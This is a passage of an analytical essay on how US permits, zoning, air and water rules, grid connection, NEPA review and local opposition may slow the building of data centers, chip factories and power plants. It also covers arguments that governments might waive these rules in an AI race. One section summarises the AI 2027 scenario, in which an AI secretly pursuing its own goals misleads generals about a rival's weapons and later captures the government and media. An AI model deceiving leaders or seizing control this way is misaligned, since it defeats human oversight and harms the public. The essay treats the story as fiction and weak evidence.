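# Permits, land use and local opposition as limits on how fast AI infrastructure can be built

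## What has to be approved before a data center, chip factory or power plant is built

Artificial intelligence depends on data centers, chip factories and power plants. A data center is one or more buildings that house computer servers and the power and cooling systems that keep them running. A chip factory, or fab, makes the processors inside those servers by etching circuits onto silicon wafers. Power plants supply electricity to both. Almost everywhere, a company needs permission from several public bodies before it can build any of these, and it usually needs some tolerance from the neighbours. How long approval takes and how often it is refused affect how quickly AI infrastructure can grow.

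Industry analysts call a data center "hyperscale" if it has at least 5,000 servers on at least 10,000 square feet, and some cover a million square feet or more, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report to the US Congress. Roughly half of a data center's electricity runs the computers and about 40 percent runs the cooling. A US Energy Department study estimated that the country's data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of national consumption, and projected that they would use 521 to 843 terawatt-hours by 2030. Those projections may be too high, because developers announce more than they build. Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time.

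The Energy Department's range implies a doubling time of about four years at the low end and a little under three at the high end. Some researchers expect far faster growth during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it and its effects on the economy speed up. They reason that once AI systems can do the work of engineers and scientists, companies will want to run enormous numbers of them, and every copy needs chips, a place to put them and power. In an industrial explosion, automated factories would also build more automated factories, and physical output itself would grow very fast. If computing capacity doubled every year, there would be 32 times as much after five years. Under today's law, most of the new sites would need the approvals described here, and each would face some regulatory lag, the time between wanting to build and having permission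 to build.

### Land and zoning

The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) states that no single agency approves a data center, and this is true across the United States. In Utah a project may have to satisfy the city or county, four state divisions for air and water, the electric utility, the Public Service Commission and sometimes a federal agency. Many of these reviews run at the same time.

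A developer first needs local approval for how the land will be used. A zoning code divides a city or county into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If the code already allows a data center on the parcel, the project counts as by-right development, and staff check the plans against written standards without a vote. Utah law generally requires no hearing for such projects. If the code doesn't allow it, the developer has to ask for a rezoning, which changes the map, or in many places for a conditional use permit, which allows one particular use on set terms. In a rezoning, planning commissioners hear from the public and elected officials vote. The officials can refuse for broad policy reasons, which staff reviewing a by-right project cannot do. Opponents therefore have the most leverage over projects that need a vote, and developers value land that already has the right zoning.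 The losing side can usually go to state court, though judges tend to leave councils wide discretion over zoning maps.

Councils can also rewrite the zoning code. Phoenix, for example, requires a 30-foot-wide landscaped strip around data center sites. The AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*, a policy guide from a research group critical of the industry, recommends at least half a mile between a data center and the nearest residential property line where data center and residential districts meet. A developer can meet the Phoenix rule with some trees and a little land, but the half-mile rule would put many suburban parcels out of reach. A council that wants time to write new rules may declare a moratorium, a temporary halt to new applications or permits. After zoning approval, a project needs building and fire permits, which cover such things as fuel storage, batteries and emergency access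 and generally involve no public comment.

The Federal Power Act leaves most decisions about where to build power plants to the states. Some types of plant also need a federal licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, at first for up to 40 years, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas, licenses private hydroelectric dams.

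### Air permits

A data center's on-site emissions come from the engines and turbines that power its servers, and chip factories release regulated gases from their manufacturing processes. Under the federal Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme, a company needs a permit before it builds a new source of air pollution. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, state and local agencies issue most of these permits for data centers, under programmes that the EPA has approved.

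The air permits a site needs depend largely on whether it counts as a major or a minor source of pollution. This is decided by its potential to emit, which is the most it could release in a year, taking into account any legal limits on its operation. A major source faces a stricter review, especially in a "nonattainment" area, where the air already fails a national standard. It also needs a separate operating permit under Title V of the Clean Air Act, which the state renews at least every five years. A minor source goes through a simpler state process.

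Enough backup diesel generators can make a data center campus count as a major source of air pollution in the permit calculation, even though most of the engines hardly ever run. Federal rules set no limit on their hours in an emergency and allow 100 hours a year otherwise, according to *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025), a summary by the law firm Sidley. For the permit calculation, however, the EPA assumes by default that each engine runs 500 hours a year. A developer can avoid major-source status by accepting a legal limit on running hours, and most campuses end up as minor sources. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025 and listed 184 New Source Review permits for them, nearly all covering backup diesels, according to *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's research arm.

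Gas turbines that supply a site's main power run all year, so they are much harder to treat as minor sources of pollution. The best-known dispute concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which set up turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data center just across the state line in Memphis. Mississippi exempts mobile generators from permits if they operate for less than a year. xAI argued that its turbines needed no permit unless they ran that long, but the EPA clarified that they did need permits (E&E News, *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power*). State regulators issued a permit in March 2026 (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*).

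The dispute continued because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue over violations. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued over 27 turbines that it says ran without a permit. The US Justice Department and Mississippi's governor asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). On October 30, 2026, the federal district court refused xAI's motion to dismiss, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. The ruling lets the suit go ahead but does not decide who is right. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, so its account of the pollution is one side's.

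The public's usual chance to object comes before a permit is issued. Utah gives people at least 30 days to comment on a draft, may hold a hearing if someone asks for one, and allows appeals to the agency and the courts. The EPA has proposed dropping the federal requirement that states notify the public and take comments before permitting minor sources, and it expects to finish the rule in 2027 (Daly 2026, *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark*, Associated Press). The agency says states should choose their own process. Critics say many states, especially in the South and Midwest, do only what federal law requires. The change would matter a good deal for data centers because so many of their permits are minor ones.

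### Water

A project may need permission to take water, to discharge it and to build in it. A data center or chip factory needs a water right if it drills a well or diverts a stream, but usually not if it buys from a city's water system. In Utah, the state advertises each application for a water right and allows 20 days for protests. The law on who may take scarce water differs sharply from state to state.

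A site that sends wastewater to the city sewer has to meet the sewer utility's conditions. A site that discharges directly into a river needs a federal Clean Water Act permit. Most states issue these permits themselves, and in Utah the process includes another comment period of at least 30 days. Permitting for construction runoff rarely causes trouble, because a builder who disturbs an acre or more files a notice and is covered by a general permit, with no separate public notice for each project.

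Filling a federally protected wetland or stream requires a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers in most states, and the state must certify that the work will meet its water quality standards. Even a single ditch can therefore bring a federal agency into an otherwise local project. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Water, air, and backup power* (2026) lists water conservation and air permits for backup generators among the three areas of greatest permitting risk for developers.

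### Grid connection

Most data centers buy their power from the local utility. Before connecting a large new customer, the utility studies whether the grid could still meet demand during the few peak hours of the year, typically the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter nights. If it couldn't, the customer waits until someone builds the missing lines or power plants. A data center that can cut its demand in those hours may get connected sooner. States have historically regulated these connections. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules for data centers and other large users.

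Each proposed power plant waits in a queue for an interconnection study, which checks whether connecting it would make the grid less reliable. FERC has set the terms for joining the grid since 2003. In 2023 it told grid operators to study projects in clusters and require more evidence that each one is serious, because speculative applications had clogged the queue.

Most new transmission lines need state approval, and they can involve people who live far from the data center. In Maryland, a utility plans a 67-mile line, partly because data center demand has outgrown the regional grid operator's forecasts. The public has less say in Utah, where state regulators use a public docket to review certain contracts between utilities and very large customers, but the law requires no public notice or comment period for the individual project.

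### Federal review under NEPA

The best-known American environmental review comes from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study environmental effects before they act or approve a project. Because NEPA regulates procedure, an agency that has honestly studied the harm a project will do may still approve it.

The depth of the study depends on the expected effects. If the agency has already found that a type of action has no significant effect, it applies a categorical exclusion and does little paperwork. If it doesn't know, it writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study that may end with a finding of no significant impact. If it expects significant effects, it prepares an environmental impact statement, the longest and most detailed review, which must also weigh alternatives to the project. Most NEPA reviews don't require an impact statement,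 according to the Congressional Research Service.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) covers any "major Federal action". A private company building on its own land takes no federal action, so NEPA applies only when a federal agency has to decide whether to lease federal land, provide federal money or grant a federal permit. Fervo Energy, Google's geothermal supplier in Utah, needed the Bureau of Land Management's approval to drill on federal land. A new reactor always requires a federal decision because it needs a federal licence. A chip factory may fall under NEPA because of a federal grant or a wetlands permit. A state air permit doesn't trigger NEPA because it is a state decision, even though the Clean Air Act is a federal law.

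A data center on private land, with city water, grid power and no wetlands, may not need review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The zoning vote and state permits then decide whether it can be built. Some states have their own versions of the law. The best known, the California Environmental Quality Act, applies to decisions by state and local agencies, so it covers many projects that NEPA does not.

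The federal government has also been narrowing which projects need NEPA review. A July 2025 executive order presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a qualifying project's cost does not require review, according to ESA's *President Trump Targets Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Deployment in Recent Executive Actions* (2025). The White House's environmental council has withdrawn the government-wide NEPA regulations, and the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), signed on December 3, 2026, excludes projects with limited federal involvement from review. The Endangered Species Act, historic preservation law and a wide range of state and local rules still apply, according to *CEQ Issues Final Rule Eliminating NEPA Regulations* (2026), a note to project sponsors from the law firm Orrick.

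Courts enforce NEPA after an agency has approved a project. Opponents sue the agency, and the judge asks whether it took a "hard look" at the project's effects. If it didn't, the court usually orders vacatur, which cancels the approval. Sometimes it instead orders remand without vacatur, which sends the approval back to the agency for correction but leaves it in force meanwhile. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Hite, 2025) explains that injunctions, which order someone to stop, are less common.

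### Four things a rule can do to a project

Some permit rules have effects other than delay, though people who argue about permits often overlook this. How much a rule would affect a fast buildout depends partly on which effect it has.

Some permit requirements can delay a project without stopping it. For example, Utah may require certain large sources of pollution to monitor the air at the site before construction, which can add about a year.

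In a nonattainment area, a new major source of air pollution has to secure emission reductions from other polluters before it gets its permit. The supply of reductions therefore limits how many gas plants can be built there, though a developer can increase that supply by paying an existing factory to cut its emissions.

Under the Coastal Zone Management Act, a state can veto a project that needs a federal permit by objecting that it conflicts with the state's coastal policies. The federal agency then cannot grant the permit unless the Secretary of Commerce overrides the objection on appeal.

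A requirement to pay makes a project more expensive but doesn't delay it. In October 2025 the Energy Department proposed that new users of 20 megawatts or more should pay 100 percent of the cost of the grid upgrades they make necessary, according to the law firm White & Case. For a company in a hurry, a cost like this may be the easiest of the four to accept.

### The critical path

A delay in one step may not delay the whole project. The finish date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, so only shortening that chain finishes the project sooner.

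Suppose a data center needs 9 months for rezoning and another 18 for construction, so the building could be ready in month 27. If the utility starts on the same day but needs 60 months to build a new line and substation, the data center can't open until month 60. Cutting the rezoning to 3 months wouldn't change that date, because the building would only stand empty for longer. Such a gap is plausible, since Lawson and colleagues note that grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center does.

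If the developer gives up on the grid and installs gas turbines, the air permit takes 12 months and the turbines another 18, for a total of 30 months. The project opens two and a half years earlier, and the air permit, which made no difference before, is now on the critical path. Speeding it up by three months brings the opening forward by three months. Beyond that, rezoning and construction take longest, and a faster air permit no longer helps.

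Developers care about the order of the steps as well as their length, because current rules bar a company from laying foundations or underground pipework for a polluting unit until it has an air permit. In September 2025 the EPA answered a request from the chipmaker TSMC, which wanted to start some work on its Arizona factory before its permit arrived. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), a general rule proposed in May 2026, would let companies build the parts of a plant that emit nothing while their application is pending. The permit would take just as long, but companies could get more of the building done during the wait.

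| Facility | Approval | Who decides | Usual point of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Zoning or rezoning | City or county | Noise, size, distance from homes |
| Data center | Air permit for backup diesels or on-site turbines | State or local air agency | Exhaust near homes; whether "temporary" turbines need a permit |
| Data center | Grid connection | Utility or grid operator, under state and federal rules | Who pays for upgrades; other customers' bills |
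| Chip factory | Air permit | State or local air agency | How much work may start before the permit |
| Chip factory | Water supply and wastewater | City utility; state water agency | Demand on local supply; what goes down the drain |
| Gas power plant | Siting, air permit and interconnection study | State agencies; grid operator | Air pollution; place in the queue |
| Nuclear plant | Federal licence, with NEPA review | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Safety and waste |
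| Any of these, if on federal land, with federal money or in wetlands | NEPA review | The federal agency making the decision | Whether the agency studied the effects properly |

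## The view that permits and politics will slow an AI buildout for years

Some people expect law and politics to hold the physical growth of AI far below what the technology allows, even if AI itself keeps improving quickly. Their argument has four premises:

1. Physical projects need other people's consent.
2. Consent runs on human time, and better AI does little to shorten it.
3. AI leaves many people worse off or afraid, so resistance grows along with the buildout.
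4. Democracies give resisters many points at which to stop a project.

If all four hold, a company could have very capable AI, plenty of money and finished designs for automated factories, and still wait years for permission to build them.

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because there are separate limits on how fast people can invent AI methods, turn them into products and adopt those products. Electrification is one of their main precedents. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production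 lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about how society adopts AI, excluding military AI. Their work supports the argument about permits mainly by suggesting that institutions change slowly even when the benefits are large. Construction is different because a hospital that adopts AI slowly is held back by its own habits, while a company that wants a data center is in a hurry and is waiting for someone else's approval.

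### Building needs consent

Few people dispute that projects need local consent, but they disagree about how much it matters. By-right projects don't need a council vote. However, a fast buildout would soon use up the land zoned for them, and councils can change that zoning once residents notice what it allows.

Better software might also reduce the number of buildings that AI needs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), then at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments for and against very fast AI-driven growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They accepted that AI is easier to regulate because it needs vast amounts of computing hardware, which has a large physical footprint. But they also cited estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a data center could do roughly 5 to 16 times as much useful work after three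 years without a new permit. The slower estimate comes from computer vision, and the faster one has a wide margin of error.

Efficiency gains of this kind help a company that wants more AI, but they do much less for one that wants more batteries, robots or steel, because factories and power plants still need land. Permits and local opposition are therefore a more serious obstacle to an industrial explosion than to progress in AI.

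### Consent runs on human time

When the law gives the public 30 days to comment on a permit, the applicant can't shorten that period with better software. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made the general point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI lie outside the AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They gave the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. The example is relevant to permits because it shows that strong reasons for reform don't guarantee reform.

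They expect these outside limits to persist even if AI learns to improve itself, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement arrives. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is some such discontinuity. oliviahelens objected in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that impacts may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't show that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies.

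Some economists reach a similar conclusion by arguing that the slowest step limits growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which every task is essential and a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks weak links.

A simplified version with two tasks shows how this works. If one task produces *a* and the other produces *b*, and the elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one can replace the other) is one half, total output is

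Y = 1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

Suppose *a* is the productivity of construction, *b* is the productivity of approval, and both start at 2. Output is then 1. If robots make construction a million times more productive and approval stays the same, output rises to just under 2, and further improvements in construction add almost nothing.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I.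 and Our Economic Future*, explains that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

Other writers think these dates are far too late. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that disagreement over weak links largely explains why economists and AI researchers expect such different growth rates. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

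Erdil and Besiroglu showed that output can grow enormously despite bottlenecks. In their example, a tenth of tasks cannot be automated, and the elasticity is again one half. Output still rises a hundredfold, because all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tenth. They noted that this assumes almost unlimited output on the automated tasks.

None of these models is about permits, which differ from an ordinary weak link in two ways. First, extra labor can't remove some of the delay. Ten times as many planners could clear a backlog of applications, but they couldn't shorten a legally required comment period and could do little about a lawsuit. In that respect a permit is a tighter bottleneck than the hundredfold example allows. Second, the delay is partly a government choice. A legislature can abolish a comment period but not the need for copper, and the BAAJA recently cut back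 NEPA review.

### Resistance grows with the buildout

In a May 2026 Gallup survey reported by the technology newsletter Platformer, 71 percent of Americans somewhat or strongly opposed building a data center in their area. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a June 2026 working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson names public backlash as the last of nine constraints on the AI race, after others such as chip factories, electricity, skilled labour and finance. He leaves out AI regulation because he thinks the US government has chosen not to regulate AI.

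Ferguson's list also suggests an objection to the whole argument. If chips or electricians run short first, slow permits may add little delay until those shortages ease.

Ferguson finds that hostility to AI crosses party lines. About 60 percent of Trump voters say they worry about how fast AI is developing, and almost 80 percent want more regulation. He is struck that Americans are reacting before they have really felt AI's effects, which he says may be paranoia or prescience.

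How long the resistance lasts depends partly on why people object. A developer can reduce noise, recycle cooling water and pay for power lines, but it can't promise that AI will spare anyone's job. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that land-use fights have become a proxy for anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. Rinehart (2026), in *The Political Backlash to Data Centers*, describes a Facebook thread about a project in Springfield, Illinois. Commenters worried about water and electricity bills, even though the facility would recycle its cooling water and the developer would pay for the transmission upgrades. One thread is weak evidence, and some commenters may not have believed the developer.

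Money might win over people who don't trust such promises. *The Data Center Fight Is a Proxy War*, by rocketforge, reports a University of Virginia survey of more than 3,200 Americans, in which 2,642 did not support a local data center. The median amount they said it would take to change their minds was $10,000. Paying that to each of 20,000 adults in a district would cost $200 million, or 2 percent of the price of a $10 billion campus, so by this estimate the industry could afford to pay for local support.

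However, some respondents said no sum would change their minds, and the researchers had to exclude them. A payment that satisfies most of a town doesn't stop the rest from going to court. The $10,000 figure also comes from a hypothetical question, and people might ask for much more once they knew how badly a company wanted the site.

It is less certain that resistance would keep growing. Narayanan told the researchers at his keynote that the backlash would get stronger if they simply accepted that AI will do much of their work. Yet his framework predicts slow effects on employment, which should give people fewer reasons to resist. The argument from friction is strongest if AI frightens people before it changes their lives, as Ferguson thinks is happening now. Opposition could fade if the feared job losses don't come. If they do, a government could try to soften the opposition by sharing the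 gains widely, though that would require legislation too.

### Many points at which to stop a project

Opponents may be able to stop a project by winning at just one stage. If a project faces five separate decisions and has a 90 percent chance of surviving each, it will survive all five about 59 percent of the time.

The developer can try more than one site, however. If it pursues three such projects in different places and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 93 percent. A county's refusal blocks only one site, and the company may lose only the time it takes to move to the next county.

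This reply is weaker in a very fast buildout, when the industry would need all three sites and many more. One town's refusal may make others more likely, because fears spread from town to town and opponents copy one another's methods. State governments can also block many sites at once. Lawmakers in at least 11 states have proposed moratoria, according to an article by Angela Huyue Zhang on interest.co.nz.

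National governments can override local ones, and many people expect them to do so if they believe they are in a race. Ferguson notes that the White House, in its legislative framework of March 2026, asked Congress to streamline federal permitting for AI infrastructure. In the same framework, it asked Congress to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centers, so even an administration determined to build quickly responded to one of the opponents' complaints.

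Emergency powers would leave less room for such bargains. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan warned in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, against "extraordinary" interventions that rely on emergency declarations or executive orders, because these bypass the processes that keep governments accountable. They had restrictions on AI companies in mind, but an emergency order to speed up construction would bypass the same processes. Their warning makes sense only if governments can set normal procedure aside.

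### Whether friction lasts, and whether it has to hold everywhere

Even if all four premises hold in the United States today, the slowdown could end later, or construction could move abroad. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on both possibilities when they discuss regulation, one of nine objections they consider to "explosive growth". They call growth explosive when world output in a year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent.

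They acknowledge that governments might restrict large training runs, require human supervision of AI in courtrooms and hospitals, or interpret copyright law so strictly that developers can't get training data. A frightening accident could create sudden demand for such rules. But they judge it unlikely that regulation will block explosive growth, for several connected reasons.

- AI that could replace human labour might raise output by several orders of magnitude, so governments would have an enormous incentive to allow it. Military advantage would add to the pressure.
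- The rules would have to hold for decades, and possibly across the whole world.
- Enforcement would get harder as training became cheaper, until governments had to monitor computing almost everywhere.

They expect the result to look more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed but not stopped the spread of weapons, than like nuclear energy regulation. Their historical precedent is England, which from the 1780s tried to keep its industrial lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from leaving the country. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s.

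Their conclusion is compatible with much of the argument from friction. They asked whether regulation could keep growth near historical rates for several decades, and they accepted that it may delay AI's economic impact. Someone who expects permits to slow construction for five or ten years can agree with nearly all of their analysis.

They were also discussing rules on training and using AI, and their reasons apply less well to buildings. Cheaper training doesn't speed up the construction of a transmission line, and a power plant can't be hidden from its neighbours the way a blueprint could be smuggled out of England. For a large plant that needs the consent of a hostile town, nuclear energy looks like the closer comparison, even though far more money is at stake in AI.

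The introduction to Erdil and Besiroglu's April 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, describes them as expecting explosive growth, but with timelines of 2045 or later. If they are right about the date, there are about two decades for governments to loosen their permit laws or for opponents to get them tightened.

England's export bans failed to keep industry from spreading to places that wanted it, which better supports the claim that one permissive country may be enough. A country that welcomes data centers and factories could similarly attract the projects that others refuse. Zhang reports that American technology executives already warn that China will win because it has cheaper energy and lighter rules.

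Investors need more than light regulation, though. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, the Gulf states may still offer permissive regulation but can no longer claim geopolitical stability. The United States is stable but increasingly inclined to regulate data centers. A permissive country would also need chips, power and capital on a very large scale to make up for projects that other countries refused. If it had them, American opponents could still keep a data center out of their own county but could do little to slow construction worldwide.

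## The view that governments will waive the rules in an AI race

Some people who expect very fast AI-driven growth think no major government would let its rules drive construction abroad for long. They agree that permits and local opposition slow construction today, but they think governments tolerate the delay only because it does them little harm. Advanced AI would make new factories and power plants far more valuable, both economically and militarily, so a state that kept delaying them would fall behind. On this view, its leaders would see this in time, and they would have the legal power to waive any rules that stood in the way.

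The economic half of this argument rests on explicit models. The political half rests mostly on guesses about how leaders behave.

### What holding back would cost

The fullest recent version of this view is Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He estimates that once AGI also runs robots, physical output could double roughly every year. Military power depends on industrial capacity, and an automated economy would need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers. A small country that had automated could therefore outgun a much more populous one that hadn't.

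At that speed a head start is worth a great deal. If output doubles every *T* years, a country that starts *d* years before an equal rival ends up with

2^(*d*/*T*)

times the rival's output. Binder's example is a two-year lead with one-year doubling, which gives four times the production. At ordinary growth of 3 percent a year, the same two years are worth about 6 percent. A government that puts up with two years of permitting today might feel differently if the delay left it with a quarter of its rival's output.

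A country can also fall behind by consuming too much of what it makes. Binder's earlier post, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), compares two countries that start out equal. One reinvests everything it makes and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

Binder accepts that regulation will slow the build-out but thinks it very unlikely to stop it, because some government would allow it. If one American state bans the robots, he argues, builders will move next door and the permissive states will collect the profits. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China will soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and any country that went ahead anyway would be far richer within a few years.

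That is a good argument against a lasting worldwide refusal. It is weaker as a prediction about any one government, because "someone" might be Texas or the United Arab Emirates while California and Germany keep their rules and accept the loss. Binder repeated his case in an interview for a Forethought podcast, which Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) announced. A reader who shared that post complained that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder likewise shows that governments could waive their rules but says very little about how likely they are to do so.

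### Whether a late starter could catch up

Under Binder's assumptions a late starter stays at a quarter of the leader's size, but it doesn't fall further behind. The research group Forethought has considered a more extreme possibility, in which growth keeps speeding up as an economy gets larger. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses the equation

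*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another. By the time the larger has grown fivefold, the smaller has grown by only about two-thirds, and the lead has widened from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1. If that is how growth works, a few years of delay could be permanent.

Davidson then raises objections to his own model. Countries trade, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, couldn't outgrow a trading bloc made up of everyone else unless AI first pushed its share above half. He is more worried about copying. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century partly because they could adopt technology others had already invented, and a country that came late to automated factories could do the same. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the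 world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He isn't sure any government would make the effort.

A state that spent three years arguing over permits could still buy or copy the robots afterwards, which makes delay less worrying. But copying also reduces that state's control. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States even if American companies lead in AI, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere and the AI companies would compete to sell to them. American permit law would not apply to those factories.

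### The zones in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the waivers might come about. It follows a fictional American AI company through the late 2020s and has two endings, one in which the company races ahead and one in which it slows down.

In the race ending, the United States and China each set up special economic zones for new factories and laboratories in 2028 to speed up a military buildup. They waive red tape inside the zones and let AI plan the work. Displaced workers move there for the high pay. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month, and most of their manufacturing capacity goes into building more capacity.

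Zones are a plausible way around local vetoes, because a government can put them where few people live and leave the rules unchanged everywhere else. Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to expect the ordinary rules to survive outside the zones. In the same year of their scenario, new drugs move through the US Food and Drug Administration at record speed, but the pace is "still excruciatingly slow".

Zones have limited space, and if factories double every year, a half-full zone will be full in one year. In the scenario, the zones are overcrowded by late 2029, governments around the world open more of them, and by early 2030 the only space left is where people live. According to the scenario, expanding into those areas would have sparked resistance earlier, but it goes ahead because by then an AI has captured the government and the media.

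In this story, AIs also help convince leaders that they are in a race. An AI that is secretly pursuing its own goals persuades American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. The scenario shows one way governments might come to waive the rules, but it is poor evidence that leaders would do so on their own judgment.

### Whether leaders would see it and could act

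Without that kind of persuasion, the economic signs might come late. Binder projects that electricity output would double in about four years after AGI and double again in another two. A country that started two years after an equal rival would have half the rival's electricity in year six. In year two, the leader would not yet have doubled its output, so voters in the slower country would see little reason to give up their hearings. Voters in the faster country might also be unhappy, since Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders.

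Fear of a rival could prompt leaders to act sooner than economic figures do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made a well-known case in 2024 for treating AI as a national security race, warns of authoritarian control if China gets superintelligence first. He also warns that racing through the most dangerous period under international pressure creates extreme risks, according to *AI acceleration* from Faster, Please! A president who believed both warnings would have reasons to hurry but also to be careful.

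Security fears can lead a government to impose restrictions as well as grant exemptions. In 2026, the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the country's strongest AI models, days after its release. Binder mentions the episode as a sign of how capable the models have become, but it also shows that a government can hold back one of its own country's leading products during an AI race.

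In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to the leader. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that this works because the companies' bosses accept token payments, rather than sue, in return for a place in the merged project. People who live next to a proposed power plant would have no such reason not to sue.

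A president would probably need an act of Congress, cooperative governors or a bold reading of emergency powers to waive local zoning or state rules on power plants. If one county refuses a factory, the company can take it to the next, but a transmission line needs permission along its whole route.

Opponents might lose some of this leverage later. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people. Full automation could let every government do the same. But the first automated factories have to be built while politicians still need votes and taxes from the people who object to their construction.

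### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

If authoritarian governments can build faster because they can ignore objections, democracies would face more pressure to do the same. In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian states have a structural advantage in industrial growth, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

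The idea has some historical support. In data covering 200 years and most countries, industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may do better than democracies. Autocratic rulers often want heavy industry for security reasons and have more tools to force it through.

But the evidence on economic growth as a whole favours democracies. Dizikes (2019) reports research by the economist Daron Acemoglu and others, which found that countries that became democracies had about 20 percent higher GDP after 25 years than they would have had otherwise. The Loop's *Playing the long game* adds that autocracies have more erratic growth and more economic crises, and notes that China's growth since the 1980s followed decades of stagnation and a famine caused by Mao's policies. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, *The Personalist Penalty* by Blattman, Gehlbach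 and Yu finds that regimes under one dominant leader or a small unchecked elite do significantly worse than both democracies and more institutionalised autocracies.

None of this refutes the narrower claim about factories. A gain of 20 percent over 25 years is about 0.7 percentage points a year, which would hardly matter in an economy that doubled every year or two. But the evidence does suggest that freedom to override objections can do harm, because a ruler whom nobody can stop will also push through bad projects. In an industrial explosion, the size of that harm would depend partly on the quality of planning, which AI might improve.

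### Rivals could agree to slow down

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published "Plan A", a counter-scenario to its *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, presents it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) as a wish list in which the United States makes only good choices and other countries behave as they plausibly would.

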